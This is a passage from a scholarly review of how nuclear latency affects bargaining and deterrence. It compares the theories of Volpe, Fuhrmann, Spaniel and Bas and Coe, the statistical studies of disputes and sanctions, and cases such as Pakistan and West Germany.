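A state that could reassure others it won't build a bomb may still become less willing to do so as its programme advances. By the time it can make bomb material, it has trained scientists, built the supporting plants and learned from years of failures, which makes the next step easier and stopping more wasteful. Scientists want to keep their budgets, officers want the weapon, and the politicians in charge of the programme gain power from it. A leader who wants to trade the programme away may find that too many people around him would lose from the deal.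 Volpe expects this to be less of a problem where the programme began as a civilian project, because promising not to build a bomb does not require a change of course.

A simpler explanation for a late refusal may be that the government wanted the bomb all along and negotiated to buy time. Volpe admits that his theory does not fully account for such a government, because it is not really trying to trade. Both explanations predict that states near a bomb will turn deals down, so a refusal alone cannot show which is right.

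Volpe combines the size of the threat with the strength of the promise to get four outcomes. The examples in the table follow his 2015 classification.

| | Strong promise of restraint | Weak promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate threat (a first working plant) | "Sweet spot": the target pays. Italy in the 1960s, West Germany 1969, Japan 1972, North Korea 1994, Libya 2003 | Impasse: talks stall. Japan 1964, North Korea 1993, Iran 2005 |
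| Severe threat (a bomb's worth of material, or nearly) | "Tough spot": a deal is possible, but the state must give up a lot. Iran 2013 | Resistance: the target turns to sanctions or containment. North Korea 2006, Iran 2009 |

Volpe's classification is weaker evidence for the middle range than it looks. North Korea moved from impasse to agreement between 1993 and 1994, as Japan did between 1964 and 1972. The classification rates the threat as moderate throughout both cases, so the promise made the difference. But the strength of a promise depends partly on what the other government thought of it, and a researcher who already knows the outcome could easily grade the promise to match. Only North Korea and Iran appear in the severe-threat row, and Washington had reasons to distrust both that had little to do with how much material they could make.

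### Can good conduct make up for being close?

Fuhrmann disagrees with Volpe about how close to a bomb a state can usefully get. He argues that being technologically closer improves deterrence, provided the state also shows restraint. He thinks a state with large plants can still show restraint, as long as it has no dedicated weapons programme. Germany and the Netherlands operate large plants today, and he sees no sign that other governments think either country is racing to a bomb.

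Japan seems to be an even better example for Fuhrmann, since it could make bomb material on a large scale, yet few people see that capability as a threat. But Volpe can reply that Japan made its promise early, when its nuclear industry was still small, and expanded the industry afterwards. The early promise may have made the later expansion tolerable. A state that reached Japan's present capability without such a promise might win few concessions by making one now.

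Game theory gives Fuhrmann some support. Benson and Wen (2012) compared a model in which a state can develop weapons secretly with one in which inspectors can verify what it does. In most of the situations they modelled, peace without a bomb was more likely with inspections than with secrecy. Secrecy also gave the state no new opportunities for extortion. If that holds outside these models, a state can let inspectors in without giving up its leverage.

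Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they study different outcomes. Volpe asks whether a state gets what it demands, while Fuhrmann mainly asks whether rivals hold back. A programme that frightens an enemy into caution may still be hard to trade for concessions, because a deal, unlike fear, requires the other side to trust the state that has the programme. But Fuhrmann also credits latency with bringing more American troops to allied countries. Those deployments are concessions, so the two theories do compete to explain them.

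To separate Volpe's explanation from Fuhrmann's, a researcher would need to compare states that all kept to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitted inspectors and did no weapons work, but differed in how close they were to a bomb. If Volpe is right, states with a breakout time of weeks should get less for their promises than states with a breakout time of a year. If Fuhrmann is right, they should get at least as much, and most failures should come from states excluded from the comparison because they hid plants or worked on weapons.

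Negotiating records could also help. A government that shares Volpe's worry would ask the other side to remove centrifuges even when inspectors had found nothing wrong, while one that shares Fuhrmann's view would settle for more inspection. The 2015 agreement with Iran combined limits and inspections, but it does not settle the question because Iran had a history of hidden plants. There may never be enough clean cases, because few states with spotless records have made open demands when a few weeks short of a bomb, and governments that expect a refusal tend not to ask.

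### Pakistan's "bargaining chip"

Pakistan does not fit easily with either theory. According to Volpe's dissertation, Pakistan tested its first centrifuges in 1976 and enriched uranium in 1978, but did not produce significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium until 1985. So in 1979 it was at the stage where he thinks a bargain is easiest.

In a State Department cable of 6 June 1979, which Volpe quotes, American officials judged that Pakistan wanted the technology partly as a "bargaining chip" and might, in return for the right concessions, hold its capability "at a stage short of actual weapons development". Pakistani officials asked the Carter and Reagan administrations for more military and economic help in return for restraint. Large-scale American aid followed in the 1980s, but Pakistan built the bomb anyway and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Volpe lists Pakistan among seven countries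 that bargained with their nuclear programmes, but does not include it in his table of selected outcomes.

One explanation is that the officials misjudged Pakistan. The cable is evidence of what they believed, and even they thought bargaining was only part of the motive. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and American aid could not undo that. If Pakistan's leaders had already decided to match India, they could offer only a delay in return for aid.

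Another explanation is that Washington stopped insisting on nuclear restraint in return for aid. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. A discussion published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, cites Pakistan as a case where other considerations took priority over non-proliferation. Washington had strong reasons to give Pakistan aid anyway and found it hard to withhold that aid over centrifuges, so Pakistan risked little by continuing its nuclear program.

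Pakistan's technical progress toward a bomb was a poor guide to whether a deal would hold. Fuhrmann can explain why Pakistan failed to reassure others, since it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was working on a weapon. He would find it harder to say how much of the aid was due to Pakistan's nuclear programme and how much to the war in Afghanistan. The best evidence would be records of what Pakistan's leaders decided in 1979. If they were willing to stop in return for concessions, Volpe's theory applies and the deal's failure needs explaining. If they were not, Volpe can say that his theory never covered Pakistan, but the American officials deciding whether to make those concessions could not have known that.

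### Why a rival would pay

Pakistan's example raises the objection that a state could accept the payment in any such deal and still build the bomb. The political scientist William Spaniel once found this objection convincing. In the acknowledgements of *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), he recalls watching President Obama urge Iran in 2009 to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear programme. Spaniel set out to write a paper showing that power politics would doom the idea, but concluded from his own model that he was wrong.

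The model appears in a chapter called *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*. Two states bargain repeatedly, with no fixed end. One can pay to build nuclear weapons, which would strengthen its bargaining position in later rounds. The other can offer concessions or start a preventive war. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an earlier version, points out that Spaniel leaves out secret building for simplicity.

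The outcome depends on the cost of the bomb and the credibility of an attack. If the rival would rather fight than face a nuclear-armed state, the state does not dare to build and gets nothing. It also gets nothing if the bomb is so expensive that it would never build one. Between those extremes, the rival offers concessions immediately and the state accepts them. The agreement lasts because the rival makes concessions in every round. If they stopped, the state would start building, but while they continue, a bomb would add too little to justify its cost. Both sides can be better off because nobody spends money on the weapon.

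### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and the latent state currently gets 0.4 of it. Building a bomb would cost that state *k* once and raise its share to *s* = 0.6 from the following year on. Both states value each year's benefit at δ = 0.9 times the previous year's.

Suppose the rival offers a share *x* every year. If the state accepts and never builds, its total is x/(1 − δ). If it takes *x* this year, builds, and gets *s* from next year, its total is x − k + δs/(1 − δ). Accepting is at least as good for the state if

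x ≥ s − (1 − δ)k/δ

When *k* = 1, the lowest share the state would accept is about 0.49, so the rival has to add about 0.09 a year to what the state already gets. When *k* = 2, the lowest acceptable share is about 0.38, which is less than the state already gets, so the threat is empty because the state would lose by carrying it out. Impatience also weakens a leader's threat. With *k* = 1 and δ = 0.8, the state would accept 0.35, so the rival again has no reason to offer more.

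With *k* = 1 and δ = 0.9, the state's total is 4.89 under the deal and 4.80 if the rival offers nothing extra and the state builds. The rival's total is 5.11 under the deal and 4.20 without it. Together they gain 1, the cost of the bomb that the state did not build. The rival keeps most of this gain because it makes the offer and concedes no more than it has to. The state still does much better than the 4.00 it would get with no nuclear option.

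So far the state has kept its word. Let *q* be the chance that it builds anyway, perhaps because a new leader takes over or because it has a hidden plant. Suppose a bomb would cost the rival 0.3 a year, and that the rival cannot take its concession back, as might be true of territory. If it refuses to pay, the state builds and the rival loses 0.3 a year. If it pays, it loses the concession for certain and 0.3 with probability *q*. Paying is worthwhile only if

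(x − 0.4) + 0.3q < 0.3

| Cost of building (*k*) | Share the state will accept (*x*) | Extra the rival pays each year | Paying is worthwhile if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38, less than it has now | Nothing | No payment needed |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

A state with a lower *k* is closer to a bomb and has less left to spend. It requires a larger concession, so the rival needs more confidence in its promise, but according to Volpe, the rival has less. If *q* is 0.3 for a state with *k* = 1 but rises to 0.5 when *k* falls to 0.2, the rival will make a deal with the state further from a bomb and refuse the closer one. Fuhrmann's position implies that good conduct can keep *q* low as *k* falls. If *q* stayed at 0.3, the rival would make a deal in both cases, and the closer state would get twice as much.

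The limits on *q* depend heavily on the concession being permanent. If the rival could withdraw the concession as soon as a bomb appeared, it would never have to live with both at once, and even a doubtful promise not to build one could be worth accepting. This is a good reason to offer a distrusted state fuel deliveries, which can be stopped, rather than land.

The example also leaves out preventive war. If the rival could see construction begin and reliably destroy the programme at a cost of less than 0.3 a year, its threat to attack would be believable and it would not need to make concessions. As Duck of Minerva explains, a very low cost of building gives the state so much bargaining power that the rival loses interest in concessions and has a reason to attack. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a summary of his research for a Stanford talk, Spaniel (2016) concludes from this that efforts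 to make nuclear weapons more expensive sometimes benefit the states that might build them.

### Early deals and late deals

Real governments seldom see a nuclear programme as clearly as the rival in Spaniel's basic model. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, assume that the rival gets only imperfect information about the state's efforts and progress. Chance affects when the programme advances and when the rival finds out. If there is no deal, the rival monitors the programme and attacks when a bomb seems imminent, but it sometimes waits too long and the state gets a bomb unexpectedly.

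In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), Bas and Coe argue that the two sides can reach a deal only if damaging conflict would occur without one. Deals are most likely when the programme is still rudimentary or when the rival believes the programme is close to success, and least likely in between. The rival would punish cheating with sanctions under an early deal and with immediate war under a late one. A late deal carries the stronger punishment, but it also has to offer the state more.

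The gap in the middle makes sense if sanctions can no longer stop the state, but the rival is not yet worried enough to fight over a suspected violation. A state that expects a generous late offer will also refuse the early one and continue its programme, so a rival known for making generous last-minute offers may be unable to secure restraint early, when smaller concessions would otherwise be enough.

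Volpe thinks the middle of the range is the best place to bargain from, while Bas and Coe find it the worst. They may disagree partly because they label programmes differently. Volpe's range starts when a state's first plant begins operating, and a rival might still regard that programme as rudimentary.

Volpe disagrees more seriously with Bas and Coe about late deals. Volpe expects a state very close to a bomb to gain less, because it must give up so much to reassure anyone. In Bas and Coe's model, such a state gains more, because the threat of immediate war makes its promise not to build a bomb believable. Both could be right if late deals bring the state larger concessions but also require it to give up more, so a fair test would have to measure what it receives and what it gives up. Bas and Coe report that the historical record supports their predictions about timing. But few states have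 had programmes worth bargaining over, and the date of a deal does not show how much either side gained from it.

### Would paying one state encourage others?

In 1975 the CIA studied allies that had used their nuclear potential to seek concessions from Washington. According to Volpe, the agency forecast that "such cases are likely to become more common". Every successful demand shows other governments what they might get. Forty years later Saudi Arabia promised to match Iran's enrichment capability while seeking a defence treaty and weapons from the United States.

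The bargaining models each have one buyer and one seller, so they leave this problem out, but the worked example gives a rough idea of its size. With *k* = 1, paying one state costs the rival 0.09 a year and avoids a loss of 0.3. If the payment leads two more states to make the same demand, the total rises to 0.27, which is still worth paying. A third imitator raises it to 0.36, and the rival would have done better to refuse the first state, assuming the others would then have made no demands.

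Imitation is slow and expensive for a country without a plant, and Volpe accepts that governments rarely invest in this technology just to have something to trade. The objection is stronger for countries that already have plants or a large nuclear industry, several of which are American allies.

Refusing concessions has side effects too. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) summarises Bas and Coe's warning that a policy meant to discourage some states from seeking the bomb may encourage others. They recommend judging each policy by its effect on each potential proliferator. For example, a threat of attack might stop a state that is years from a bomb but lead one that is close to speed up its work.

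The wider treaty system also limits how many states can hold out for concessions. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the superpowers had to work together to coerce some states into compliance, and that this was feasible only because most others complied voluntarily. If many ordinary members started to demand special concessions, the arrangement would become much harder to sustain. The risk is greatest with large public rewards for states that broke the rules. A security guarantee for an ally that kept the rules is less likely to prompt similar demands, although other allies will notice it.

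### Can the payer keep its side?

The country making concessions also has to promise to continue them, and not to attack once the other state has given up its best protection. Spaniel gives doubt about such promises as one of the main reasons states build bombs even though a deal would be better for everyone. A state that expects to lose the ability to build a bomb also expects the concessions to stop when that happens, so it may build one while it still can.

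In the worked example, the rival pays an extra 0.09 a year because the state could still build a bomb at a cost of 1. If dismantling its plants raised that cost above 1.8, the state would no longer gain by building, and the rival would have no reason to keep paying. A state that wants lasting payments therefore has to keep some of the capability that worries the rival. It could ask for everything in advance, but then the rival would have to trust it to keep the deal after being paid.

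A promise not to attack may be harder to believe than a promise to pay. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), drawing on earlier work by James Fearon, explain that bargaining can break down if striking first brings a large enough advantage, because at least one side cannot credibly promise not to attack. Some of Volpe's methods of reassurance increase that advantage. For example, building a plant above ground makes a state's promise more believable because others could bomb it, but that vulnerability also makes a first strike more tempting. Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2003 and had no nuclear deterrent when Western governments helped overthrow its leader in 2011.

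Elections add to the difficulty, since a new government may not want to honour its predecessor's agreement. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2019) recommended that American presidents consult Congress more closely on non-proliferation deals, to reduce the risk of later sanctions that violate them. It thought requiring the Senate to approve every deal as a treaty was probably unrealistic, and suggested letting Congress vote to disapprove a deal instead. Congress had that chance with the Iran agreement in 2015 and did not block it, but a new president withdrew in 2018.

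## What statistical studies find about latent states

A deal such as the 2015 agreement with Iran can fail for reasons that have little to do with how close the state is to building a bomb, so one case is weak evidence about whether latency helps. Political scientists have therefore compared many states over many years to see whether other states attack latent states less often, sanction them more, or treat them better, but their results conflict.

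### Are latent states attacked less often?

Much of this research uses a list of enrichment and reprocessing plants that Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published in 2015. The list covers 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012, according to *Almost Nuclear*, Martinec's slide presentation on their article. It includes each plant's size and purpose, whether the IAEA inspected it, and whether the owner built it secretly or with foreign help.

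Fuhrmann and Tkach then added latency to an existing statistical model of how military disputes begin. The model covers every pair of states in each year from 1945 to 2000, with a separate observation for each state's conduct towards the other. The outcome is whether that state started a "militarised interstate dispute" by threatening or using military force. States were less likely to start one against a latent state. The difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and it hardly changed when the researchers allowed for active bomb programmes on either side.

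Martinec points out that Fuhrmann and Tkach did not examine whether a dozen plants deter more than one does, or why latency might deter. They also could not be sure they had found every secret plant.

*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) used an expanded version of the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It defined latency more strictly. According to Malandra's slide presentation, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency by Mehta and Whitlark*, a plant had to be working, larger than a laboratory and on the state's own soil. Only 22 states without nuclear weapons met this test at some point between 1945 and 2012. Mehta and Whitlark counted only disputes in which people died, to see what happens when the danger is serious. They also examined American aid, American sanctions, and whether a state got what it demanded when it made a military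 threat.

Mehta and Whitlark concluded that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no less likely to be targets, and their threats were no more successful. The United States was also more likely to impose sanctions on them. Mehta and Whitlark expected Iran's latency to do its economy and security more harm than good after the 2015 agreement.

The finding on sanctions is stronger evidence than the finding on deterrence. Fatal disputes are rare and the study had only 22 latent states, so it could easily have missed a moderate deterrent effect. But governments may have imposed the sanctions in response to something other than latency. Malandra's listed control variables include alliances, rivalries, wealth, type of government and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not whether the state was trying to build a bomb. The study could therefore have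 found the same average even if governments sanctioned weapons programmes and ignored civilian plants.

### Do latent states start more disputes?

A government that thinks its enrichment plant protects it might take more risks abroad. Fuhrmann and Tkach found no robust evidence of this, but Mehta and Whitlark found that latent states started more fatal disputes.

A 2024 analysis combined Fuhrmann and Tkach's data with a measure of how far a leader can rule without answering to anyone else. For an average pair of states, the predicted chance that a state without latency would start a dispute in a given year was about 0.00015. For a latent state, it was about 0.00021, roughly 40 percent higher.

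Both probabilities are tiny because most pairs of states are far apart and have little to fight about. A state with 150 such average partners would start a dispute about once in 44 years without latency and once in 32 years with it. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because real disputes are concentrated among neighbours and rivals. The increase was less certain when the analysis compared each pair of states only with itself at other times, and was then statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level.

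Personal dictatorships accounted for most of the increase. The measure of personal rule runs from zero to one, and latency made a statistically detectable difference only above about 0.66. Most governments score close to zero or one, so the exact cut-off depends on the few cases in between.

Personal dictators were also more likely to acquire latency, with a predicted chance of 9.9 percent compared with 5.3 percent for other governments. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the plant from the character of the ruler who ordered it. To address this, the analysis compared dictators with and without latency, and those with it started more disputes. But a dictator who is planning a more aggressive foreign policy may build the plant as part of that plan.

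The same analysis found that latent states were targets less often. This gives Fuhrmann and Tkach some support, but it isn't independent, because most of the data are theirs.

### Does the United States cooperate more with latent states?

In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) looked for rewards to latent states rather than attacks on them. They used event data, which record individual actions by one government towards another, such as an offer of talks. An enrichment plant leaves other governments unsure what its owner intends, and the researchers argued that this uncertainty gives the United States a reason to cooperate with some latent states in the hope of keeping them from building a bomb.

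Statistical research found that the United States made more cooperative approaches to states with openly acknowledged laboratory-scale plants, but fewer to states that tried hard to hide their plants, whether these were laboratories or larger pilot plants.

Both theories of nuclear bargaining are consistent with this finding. Volpe would expect a small programme to attract offers because its owner can still convincingly promise restraint. Fuhrmann would point to the openness, since a restrained state should be willing to show its plants to others.

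Poor relations with the United States may explain the result for secret plants more simply. A plant that Washington did not know about could not have discouraged it from cooperating. States that hide nuclear work from the United States are often on bad terms with it already, and would receive fewer friendly approaches even without a plant. A friendly approach is also a much smaller step than a security guarantee or a large aid package, so an increase in friendly approaches does not necessarily mean that latency wins major concessions.

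### Rivals before and after

In *Reaping Rewards*, the statistical chapter of his book, Fuhrmann (2024) examines what happens to fatal disputes, international crises, foreign-policy preferences and American troop deployments when states become latent. To test foreign-policy preferences, he measures how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that two rivals score 0.50 on a scale of voting similarity before one of them opens an enrichment plant, and 0.56 a few years later. The rise of 0.06 may have nothing to do with the plant, because votes at the United Nations change for many reasons. So the researcher looks at other pairs of rivals in which neither state became latent. If their similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.52 over the same years, the estimated effect of latency is the difference between the two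 changes:

(0.56 − 0.50) − (0.52 − 0.50) = 0.04

That is 8 percent of the starting level. Fuhrmann also used matching and weighting, which give more influence to comparison pairs that resembled the latent pair beforehand.

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the two groups and anything that affects both equally. It works only if the groups would have moved in parallel if no state had become latent. No one can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups were moving in parallel before the plant opened. The textbook chapter *Difference-in-Differences* recommends plotting both groups over time as a first check.

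Fuhrmann separated states by their governments' intentions. When a restrained state became latent, its voting similarity with its rival rose by 8 to 12 percent, and the improvement lasted at least six years. When the state was racing to a bomb, similarity fell by 10 to 32 percent. If these are changes relative to the starting level, a pair that began at 0.50 would rise to between 0.54 and 0.56 with restraint, or fall to between 0.34 and 0.45 with racing. The loss from racing could therefore be larger than the gain from restraint, and its size is much less certain.

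In a December 2024 talk about the book, Fuhrmann said the other outcomes followed a similar pattern. Restrained latent states experienced fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. If they were American allies, the number of US troops on their soil increased after a short delay. Fuhrmann acknowledges in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that troop deployments and foreign-policy alignment are partly deterrence and partly compellence. States that had the plants but showed no restraint deterred conflict much less reliably and faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack. In May 2025 Fuhrmann again said that rivals were more likely to adopt favourable policies towards restrained states and to oppose those pursuing a bomb.

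### How often do nuclear programmes provoke attacks?

Attacks on nuclear plants are too rare for most statistical methods. So after Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting cases in which governments had seriously considered an attack, as well as actual attacks. Their data set covers 1941 to 2000. They described the work on the political science website Good Authority.

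Several governments considered attacking nuclear programs in China, South Africa and Pakistan but never did, and all three countries went on to build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy's officials discussed destroying China's plants with tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack South Africa's Y Plant, but it declined. Indira Gandhi approved an Indian raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but her government called it off at the last minute.

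Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear plants or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, as when Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Only a handful took place outside a war.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) found that a history of violent conflict between two states made an attack on a nuclear program more likely. The estimated coefficient was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figure in 2020 from the original data and code. This rules out a mistake in the calculation, but they did not check whether the finding would hold with other data or methods.

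The type of government also mattered, since every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. Fuhrmann mentions no planned raid on Japan or the Netherlands, although both have run sensitive nuclear plants for decades. Latency therefore seems to provoke attacks mainly when the latent state is already in a violent conflict with a state able to carry one out.

The prospect of retaliation did not seem to hold attackers back, which is a more awkward finding for deterrence. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states will accept serious consequences to stop a bomb they find threatening enough. Yet the histories of individual decisions show that the expected consequences sometimes mattered. The United States decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, and Indian officials feared international condemnation if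 they attacked Kahuta.

Statistics can miss this kind of caution because the most dangerous enemies are both the most tempting to disarm and the most able to retaliate. If potential attackers consider more raids against such enemies but abandon some for fear of retaliation, the threat of retaliation may appear to make no difference on average. A count that includes abandoned plans also includes cases where deterrence worked at the last moment.

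### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things under the name of latency, and most of the outcomes differ as well.

| Study | What counts as latency | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Enrichment or reprocessing, including laboratories | Disputes of any severity, 1945–2000 | Latent states are targets less often |
| Mehta and Whitlark | Working plants larger than a laboratory | Fatal disputes, US sanctions, success of military threats, 1945–2012 | More sanctions and no deterrence |
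| Mattiacci and colleagues | Open and secret plants | Cooperative approaches by the US | More for open laboratories, fewer for secret plants |
| Fuhrmann | Enrichment or reprocessing, separated by restraint | UN votes of rivals, 1946–2010 | Closer to restrained states, further from racing ones |

The difference in coding does not support the theory of latent deterrence. States with only a laboratory are usually years from a bomb, so if being close to a bomb deters, the effect should be clearer when researchers exclude those states. Yet Mehta and Whitlark excluded them and found no deterrence, whereas Fuhrmann and Tkach had found it with them included. The stricter standard also left fewer cases, and the two teams counted different kinds of dispute, so we cannot tell from these results which change mattered. Rerunning both analyses on the same disputes, using each definition in turn, would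 resolve much of this uncertainty.

Mixing restrained and unrestrained states can also hide real effects. Suppose latency makes rivals 10 percent friendlier, on some measure, towards the two thirds of latent states that are restrained, and 20 percent less friendly towards the third that are racing to a bomb. The average effect is zero, so a researcher who did not separate the two groups would conclude that latency makes no difference, although it affected every state in the sample. Fuhrmann and Tkach controlled for active bomb programmes, but this only adjusts the average for the presence of a programme and does not test whether latency works differently in states that have one.

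Some of the findings are compatible because they concern different relationships. For example, the United States might sanction a latent state while that state's regional rival becomes more cautious. Mehta and Whitlark tested bargaining with a dataset of demands backed by military threats. Their test therefore doesn't cover an ally that hints at building a bomb to get a better defence treaty, or Pakistan's request for American aid in 1979. A lack of success with military threats is little evidence against Volpe, because most of the bargains Volpe describes don't involve them.

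### Does latency cause these changes?

States do not acquire enrichment plants at random, and governments may seek latency because they feel threatened. Threatened states face more disputes whatever they build, so a simple comparison would then make latency look less effective as a deterrent than it is. This may partly explain why Mehta and Whitlark found no deterrent effect.

The same problem can bias results in the other direction when researchers follow a state over time. A government is most likely to order a plant when relations with its rival are at their worst. Proving the technology takes about six years on average, and by then tension may have fallen on its own. An improvement after the plant opens would then look like a benefit of latency. Checking for parallel trends in the year or two before the opening would not rule this out, because the comparison needs to start from the decision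 to build.

The finding on troop deployments is open to the same doubt. Fuhrmann interprets the increase as reassurance from an American government worried that its ally might build a bomb. But a growing threat from a common enemy would give the ally a reason to build plants and the United States a reason to send troops, even if American officials never thought about the plants. Difference-in-differences cannot rule this out if the threat affects the latent state alone, because the method removes only the effects of dangers that all the states being compared face equally.

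Another problem is that restraint may result from good relations as well as cause them. A government that is making peace with its neighbour has less reason to race to a bomb, and the peace itself may lead the two to vote alike at the United Nations. Restrained states may also be more democratic, or closer to the United States, than states that race. Matching can correct for such differences only if the researcher has measured them.

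Restraint is also difficult to observe. Fuhrmann coded what each latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what the state's rival thought it was doing. He named this as one of the two biggest challenges he faced. Governments disagree about the same programme. France supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor for peaceful purposes and the IAEA had it under safeguards, but Israel regarded it as the centre of a bomb programme. Officials within one government also disagree, as when some Israeli officials read Iran's intentions differently from Prime Minister Netanyahu.

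If coders misjudge some perceptions at random, the difference between restrained and unrestrained states will look smaller than it is, and Fuhrmann's estimates would be too cautious. Hindsight is more worrying because historians know which countries later built a bomb or suffered an attack, and this may influence how they judge earlier conduct. Fuhrmann considers his statistics "kind of secondary" to his case studies, where he can look at what rivals believed at the time.

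Votes at the United Nations are a weak measure of concessions. They are useful to researchers because nearly every state votes every year, which is not true of treaties or aid. But a vote usually requires little sacrifice from a government, and two rivals can vote more alike without either giving up territory, money or military plans.

The similarity score also rises whether the rival moves towards the latent state or the latent state moves towards its rival. The second possibility is a particular concern for restrained states, because a government that wants to reassure others might start voting for arms-control resolutions that its rival already supports. The 8 to 12 percent increase could then partly measure the restraint itself. It would help to examine changes in each state's votes separately and to exclude resolutions on nuclear weapons.

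Given these problems, Fuhrmann's results support a link between racing to a bomb and worse relations more strongly than they support the claim that restraint wins concessions. The fall in voting similarity fits the independent evidence on attacks that states considered, and it is hard to explain as a by-product of reassurance. The gains from restraint are smaller and have more alternative explanations. Fuhrmann's voting data don't cover events since 2010, including the bombing of Iran in June 2025.

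### What leaders believed

Many officials have nevertheless been confident that latency works. Fuhrmann looked for evidence of what leaders thought in ten countries. Brazil's National Security Council claimed in a secret 1978 document that nuclear latency "increases the political, economic bargaining power of the country". The same view appears in other Brazilian archival documents.

The Spanish newspaper *El País* reported in 1987 that officials saw Spain's capacity to make nuclear weapons as a powerful deterrent against North African countries, with which Spain feared a military conflict.

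The Brazilian document is better evidence of sincere belief. It was written in secret for Brazil's own government, so its writers had no foreign audience to impress, although they may have wanted to justify an expensive programme. Spanish officials speaking to a newspaper could have been trying to create the deterrent they described. Neither source shows that anyone else changed course. Showing that would require records of North African governments considering Spain's nuclear plants before deciding what to do, or similar records from the countries Brazil was bargaining with.

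A mistaken belief in the benefits of latency can still affect events. A leader who overestimates the protection latency gives may start disputes he would otherwise have avoided, as the higher rate among personal dictators suggests. The same belief can also make a government content to stop short of a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks the benefits of latency help to explain why only ten countries have built nuclear weapons when many more could have. That explanation could hold even if the benefits were small or imaginary, as long as the governments expected them.

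## Bargaining with an ally: Japan, South Korea, West Germany and Saudi Arabia

Several American allies and partners have used their nuclear plants, or the prospect of acquiring some, to worry the United States, whereas Spanish officials hoped their country's plants would worry governments in North Africa. The ally usually wants firmer protection or better nuclear technology, and the United States wants it to remain without nuclear weapons.

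A protector is very unlikely to bomb its ally's nuclear plants, so an ally can move closer to a bomb at less risk than an enemy can. But the protector often supplies the ally's reactor fuel, weapons and defence, and can threaten to withhold them. It can also station troops in the ally's country in return for the ally not building a bomb, and withdraw them if it does.

An ally that trusts its protector completely has little reason to build a bomb, so its threat to do so is hard to believe. Distrust makes the threat believable, but then another promise of protection may not satisfy the ally.

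### The protector's threat to leave

Volpe treats the ally as the one applying pressure. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) examines how the protector pressures the ally. Many scholars had argued that a powerful state keeps its allies from building nuclear weapons by guaranteeing their security. Gerzhoy concluded from West Germany's history that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally.

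Miller (2016) sets out the reasoning behind Gerzhoy's article in a review, *Article Review 50*. An ally in a dangerous region can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it will want a bomb as insurance however strong the guarantee looks. By Gerzhoy's count, twelve of 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. To stop such an ally, the protector has to threaten to leave if the ally continues its nuclear effort and promise to stay if the ally gives it up. Whether this works depends on how much the ally relies on the protector's forces.

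The protector now faces its own version of the threat-assurance trade-off, and a small example shows why. Suppose an ally rates its security at 1 with protection, 0.6 with a bomb but no protection, and 0 with neither. Building a bomb subtracts 0.2 from that rating. Let *u* be the ally's estimate of the chance that the protector will abandon it anyway.

If the protector would tolerate a bomb, the ally expects 1 − *u* if it stays unarmed and (1 − *u*) + 0.6*u* − 0.2 if it builds, so building is better when *u* is above one third. If the protector is certain to leave over a bomb, the ally expects 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from building, which is better only when *u* is above 0.6. The threat to leave therefore stops an ally that puts the chance of abandonment at 0.5. But if the threat raises the ally's estimate to 0.65, the ally builds anyway.

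In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) expects that a protector's threats to leave will backfire in roughly this way. He argues that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the conventional troops stationed on or near their territory, and start to consider a bomb when they expect those troops to go. Threatening to withdraw more troops therefore makes the problem worse. He thinks the protector does better by using the ally's dependence on its trade and technology as leverage. He also thinks that many allies without that dependence gave up the bomb for their own reasons.

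### West Germany and the treaty

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. Its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, later told President Kennedy that this obligation held only as long as circumstances stayed the same. Circumstances had already begun to change in the mid-1950s, when the Eisenhower administration was relying more on nuclear weapons and looking for ways to spend less on soldiers. West Germans had reason to fear both that American troops would leave and that NATO would fight with nuclear weapons in their place. A NATO exercise in 1955 simulated a nuclear war with more than five million West German casualties.

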